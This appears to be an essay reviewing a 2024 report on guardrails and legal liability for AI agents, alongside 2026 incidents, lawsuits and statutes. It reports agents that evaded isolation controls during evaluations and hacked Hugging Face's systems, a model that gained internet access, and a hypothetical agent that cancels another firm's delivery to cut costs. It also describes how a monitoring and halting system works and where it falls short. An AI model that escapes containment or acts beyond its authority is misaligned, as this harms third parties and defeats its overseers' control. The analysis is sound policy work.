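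Others besides the agent's provider may see the data. If the provider's terms allow it to access the data, police with a warrant can probably obtain the data too. Hackers might steal it, and the provider might sell it if the provider has kept the right to.

A provider could record the agent's actions but not the text it read. This would protect the user's correspondence, but the investigator would see the payment without learning whether a malicious email caused it. Deleting logs after a few days would limit what hackers could steal, but the victim may not notice the fraud until the logs are gone. The bank and other services also keep their own records, so in principle no single company needs the complete history, but investigators would then have to get records from each of them.

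Toner and colleagues describe a partial solution from another field. Online platforms can detect known images of child sexual abuse by comparing a digital fingerprint of each photo with a database, so nobody has to look at the photos. But the platform still needs access to unencrypted images. The method also suits agents less well because it finds only what is already in the database, and an agent may fail in a new way.

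The 2024 report leaves open what to log and who should have access to the logs. One reasonable approach would be to record payments and other hard-to-reverse actions in full, and everything else in much less detail. This would still expose some sensitive data, but only where the log is most likely to be useful.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in is a hard test of the 2024 report's list. OpenAI had reduced some safeguards during internal cybersecurity evaluations to see the full extent of the models' abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident.

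Because safeguards in the model were reduced, OpenAI depended more on the system layer, which failed to contain the agents. After that, only Hugging Face's own defences remained. The most relevant guardrails for such an incident are monitoring, interruptibility and access control. Logs can help investigators reconstruct it afterwards, and privacy is less of an obstacle here because the agents were working on a company test rather than for customers. Requiring agents to identify themselves would probably have achieved little, since these agents were already evading stronger controls.

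The 2024 list has no separate entry for isolating an agent from the internet and other systems. The closest is a brief recommendation to secure the environment in which the agent runs. The report treats a simulated environment mainly as a way to make testing safer, but the break-in showed that a test can itself be dangerous if the agents can get out.

In August, after the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system added about 20% to the computation needed for the work it covered, a rare public figure for a guardrail's overhead. OpenAI took these measures partly because of the break-in, but its *Pacing model development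 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities.

These measures did not stop a research model from gaining limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it treats a full "safety case", like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration for now.

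In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system tracks research jobs and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (凤凰网, 2026) explains the mechanism. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the models in training. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay can reach 35 seconds because that software temporarily stores earlier permissions.

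Control Room is a good example of interruptibility. It fails safely, because the models it covers stop if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, but this means a fault could halt a great deal of research. It also has limits as a defence against a break-in. The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop a job, not when the problem begins. An agent may be able to do a lot before anyone notices, and halting it does not undo what it has already done.

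### Agents inside AI companies

Many of the 2024 guardrails assume an agent is a product with a user who can approve its actions and whose data needs protection. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no such user. The incident led Toner to argue that oversight must also cover internal use.

*When AI Builds AI*, whose first-listed author was Toner, gives another reason. Companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. If AI speeds up that research, the best internal models may move further ahead of the public ones, and outsiders will know less about the most important systems. Competition also gives companies a reason to automate quickly, which leaves employees less time to review what agents do. CSET therefore asked policymakers to consider whether broad AI rules should cover internal use and, if so, how. It noted that the EU's AI Act, for example, might not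 apply to models that a company uses internally outside the EU.

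## Who is liable when an AI agent causes harm

The legal half of the 2024 report starts from the premise that much US law already applies to AI agents. Toner and colleagues cite the Federal Trade Commission's announcement that there was "no AI exemption" from laws on civil rights, competition and consumer protection. An agent that works in healthcare or finance also falls under that sector's rules. The participants were less sure how particular rules would apply, especially when an agent causes harm that nobody intended.

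### One cancelled delivery

Tort law deals with compensation for wrongful harm, and Toner and colleagues describe three standards it can use. Negligence, the most common, applies when someone had a duty to others, took less than reasonable care, and so caused an injury. Under strict liability, a person is liable for harm however careful they were, but this standard mainly covers "abnormally dangerous" activities such as using explosives or keeping wild animals. Product liability applies to a commercial seller whose product was defective at the time of sale. It resembles strict liability for manufacturing defects and negligence for defects in design or instructions.

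Agency law covers agents, people who act on behalf of others, such as employees and brokers. The person an agent acts for is the principal, who may have to pay for harm the agent causes. Lawyers call this vicarious liability.

In a hypothetical case, a shop's manager tells an AI agent to cut costs. The agent finds a cheap delivery slot that a nearby caterer has already booked, so it cancels the caterer's delivery through a booking system that both firms use. The caterer can't supply an event and loses $40,000. The shop bought the agent from an app developer, which built it on another company's model.

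| Route | Whom the caterer could sue | What it would have to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The shop, the app developer or the model developer | The defendant owed it a duty, was careless, and so caused the loss | There is often no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss |
| Strict liability | Probably the shop | Using the agent was abnormally dangerous and caused the loss | Booking deliveries is nothing like using explosives |
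| Product liability | The app developer or the model developer | The agent was a product with a defect, and the defect caused the loss | Courts have generally not held software companies liable for harm to users |
| Agency law | The shop, or whoever else counts as the principal | The AI was legally the principal's agent and committed a tort within its authority | On the prevailing view, software cannot be a legal agent |

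The facts support a negligence claim. The manager gave the agent a vague goal and let it cancel bookings without approval. The app developer could have blocked the agent from changing other firms' orders. The model developer is harder to blame because it may not have known that anyone was using its model to book deliveries.

But the caterer could prove all this and still get nothing. Toner and colleagues concede that tort law works far better for physical harm than for purely financial loss. One mistake can cost many people money, including the caterer's staff, its suppliers and the host of the event, and courts have been reluctant to make a careless person pay them all. They usually limit liability to injury and property damage, and expect businesses to cover other losses through contracts and insurance. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims from businesses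 that had lost income because of a huge gas leak nearby. If the shop's agent had switched off the caterer's freezer and spoiled $40,000 worth of food, the claim would be much easier to make, even though the loss would be the same.

The caterer might do better with a contract claim against the delivery company, if the terms of service allow one. Some torts, such as fraud and intentional interference with a contract, cover purely financial loss, but they generally depend on what the defendant knew or intended, and the shop's manager had never heard of the caterer's booking.

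### State of mind and legal personhood

If a human employee had knowingly cancelled the caterer's delivery to save the shop money, the caterer could point to the employee's intentions. With an AI agent, there may be nobody who had the necessary state of mind. Toner and colleagues worry that if courts decide AI systems have no mental states, users and developers could escape vicarious liability too. Ayres and Balkin also worry, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, that rules based on intention might leave some harm without a remedy.

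Judges could get around this by attributing a state of mind to the agent, as they already do to corporations. In the caterer's case, they might infer it from a log showing that the agent had identified the booking as another firm's before cancelling it. They could instead ignore intentions and ask whether the conduct met an objective standard of care. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI. This seems right, because otherwise the law would reward companies for automating the decisions that are most likely to hurt someone.

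Courts or legislatures could go further and make an AI agent a legal person. Several workshop participants stressed that this would not mean treating it as a human being. Corporations are legal persons because this is useful for trade and lawsuits, and lawmakers could design a similarly limited status for AI agents. The caterer could then sue the agent itself. But personhood wouldn't give the agent any money, so a $40,000 judgment would be worthless unless the law also required assets or insurance to back the agent. Personhood might also help the shop and the developers, who could argue that the caterer should collect from the agent instead of from them.

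O'Keefe et al. (2025), whose lead author also worked on the 2024 report, propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents, a change they compare to the invention of corporate personhood. They mainly want developers to build agents that obey a broad range of existing laws, which today's models can read and reason about. This might stop an agent from cancelling the delivery, but someone would still have to pay for the harm when it didn't.

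### Lior and Kolt on agency law

According to the endnotes of the 2024 report, the two authors who disagreed about agency law were Anat Lior, who favoured using it for AI, and Noam Kolt, who had reservations.

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues for strict liability. She starts from the fact that an AI system is "judgment-proof", meaning a victim can't collect damages from it. When a human employee can't pay, the victim can already collect from the employer under *respondeat superior*, a doctrine that makes employers liable for torts their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. Lior would hold the human or company behind an AI system liable in the same way.

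Lior's reason is that the principal is best placed to prevent accidents, insure against them and decide how much to use the agent. The last point distinguishes strict liability from negligence. A careful shop that is liable only for negligence can ignore the accidents that care doesn't prevent. If it has to pay for those too, it will use the agent only where the benefits exceed the full cost. She also thinks that courts using the rival analogies, which compare AI to products, animals or "electronic persons", end up looking for the human in control, so they may as well start there.

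Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds agency law useful for understanding the problems but doesn't try to apply it directly. He reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the American rules, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, though the qualifier "at present" leaves room for change.

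Kolt also doubts that the usual methods for controlling agents would work on AI agents. Employers motivate people with pay and the threat of punishment, but software may not respond to either. Human supervisors may be too slow to monitor an AI agent, and what an agent "knows", and therefore should have disclosed, is an open scientific question. Agency law might also encourage companies to control their AI agents less, because a principal's liability often depends on how much control it has over the agent.

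The objections about pay and punishment barely weaken Lior's proposal, since she wants to influence the principal and not the software. The objection about control is more serious, because if the shop could show that it had no practical say in how the agent cut costs, a court might decide that the shop was not the principal.

This raises the question of who the principal is. Toner and colleagues consider the user the obvious choice in many cases, because the user sets the goal. They think this works less well when an agent does something very different from what the user wanted, or when a chatbot contributes to a user's suicide. One participant proposed naming several principals, such as the user, the app developer and the model developer. But these principals may want different things from the agent, and a court would still have to divide the blame among them.

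Kolt would consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. In the caterer's case, this would first be the app developer, which could have protected every other firm in the booking system with one change to its software. The shop might also be liable, for a smaller share, because it could have restricted the agent's permissions. The weakness of this test is that the model developer may be by far the richest of the three but the least involved. *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a 2026 review of this literature, describes another test, based on each party's involvement, supervisory power and direct control over what the agent does.

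Other scholars are also divided. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) is close to Kolt's position and treats the law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, thinks agency law can't currently deal with principals who remain in the background, but would adapt it rather than abandon it. Lior was still making her case in 2025 on the podcast *Scaling Laws* with Kevin Frazier.

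Lior and Kolt both want people and companies to be held responsible for what their AI agents do, so they agree on more than the endnotes suggest. They disagree about whether agency law should decide who pays, and Kolt doesn't share Lior's commitment to making principals pay regardless of fault.

### Industry standards and insurance

In a negligence case, a jury has to decide what counts as reasonable care, and it often compares the defendant with the rest of the industry. Voluntary promises can therefore acquire legal force. Toner and colleagues give as examples the safety commitments that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. If most developers promised to test their agents in a certain way and one didn't, a victim's lawyers could use this as evidence of carelessness.

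Following industry practice can also protect a defendant, especially if courts apply the "professional care" standard they use for doctors and lawyers, under which the profession itself decides what counts as adequate care. Under the ordinary standard, a jury can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, even though most other tugs had none either.

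The 2024 report cites credit cards as a counterexample to companies' frequent objection that liability would slow innovation. When card providers became liable for fraud, they developed better security, and fraud fell. Insurance can have a similar effect, because insurers have a reason to assess risks accurately and developers can lower their premiums by making agents safer.

The credit card example is encouraging, but card fraud was a fairly easy case because it is frequent and easy to count, so providers could see which measures worked. Nobody has comparable data on AI agents, and insurers may find rare, very large accidents almost impossible to price. The example still suggests a solution for the caterer. Card fraud is a purely financial loss, and the United States wrote a specific rule on who pays for it instead of leaving it to tort law. Legislators could do the same for unauthorised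 transactions by AI agents.

Tort law has other limits, according to the report. Many victims can't afford to sue, and suing two technology companies over $40,000 could easily cost more than that. Damages are paid only after the harm, although the prospect of paying them may deter some of it. Tort law also deals poorly with mental or emotional harm, and with many small losses that add up to a large one unless the victims can join a class action.

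### New statutes and cases

California has answered one of the report's questions by statute. AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). This applies regardless of how a court views the AI's state of mind.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. The shop couldn't argue that the agent acted on its own, but it could claim that nobody would have expected an instruction to cut costs to lead the agent to cancel a stranger's delivery. It could also blame the app developer. AB 316 doesn't specify who the principal is or address the caterer's problem with purely financial loss.

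*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, concerns agency more directly. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the court let him proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers that used its software, because they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 the court let him pursue the age claims on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

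The agent in this theory is Workday, a company, so the court didn't have to decide whether software can be an agent. The case partly answers who can be liable, since a developer may be directly responsible for decisions its customers hand over to it. But that answer rests on federal discrimination laws that cover employers' agents, and the caterer has no equivalent law to rely on.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of carelessness. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, and that could include a model developer. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if a company refuses. These rules would remove several obstacles in an American product claim. But they wouldn't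 help a European caterer, because only individuals can claim, and the directive covers injury, property damage and data loss, not lost profits alone.

The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in November over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies instead on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the case is unlikely to settle how negligence, product liability or agency law applies to AI agents.

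California's allegations against OpenAI show how a plaintiff can avoid the question of what an AI agent intended. The state calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and focuses on what the company knew. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which matters because AB 316 still lets defendants contest foreseeability. The principal is easy to identify here because OpenAI developed the models and ran the tests itself.

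The suit also bears on voluntary commitments. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about monitoring and secure test environments, and broke its own internal policies. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If the state wins on this point, a safety promise could become grounds for a deception claim as well as evidence of reasonable care. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

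The financial penalties may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements or the people who saw them. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit and would probably have to bring its own claim for its losses.

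Other plaintiffs are combining legal theories, as the 2024 report expected. Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In November, four nonprofits sued five AI companies under the same unfair competition law that California is using. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. Few of these victims would have lost enough to justify suing on their own. A court order could protect them before the next incident, but a judge would first have to decide which safeguards are adequate.
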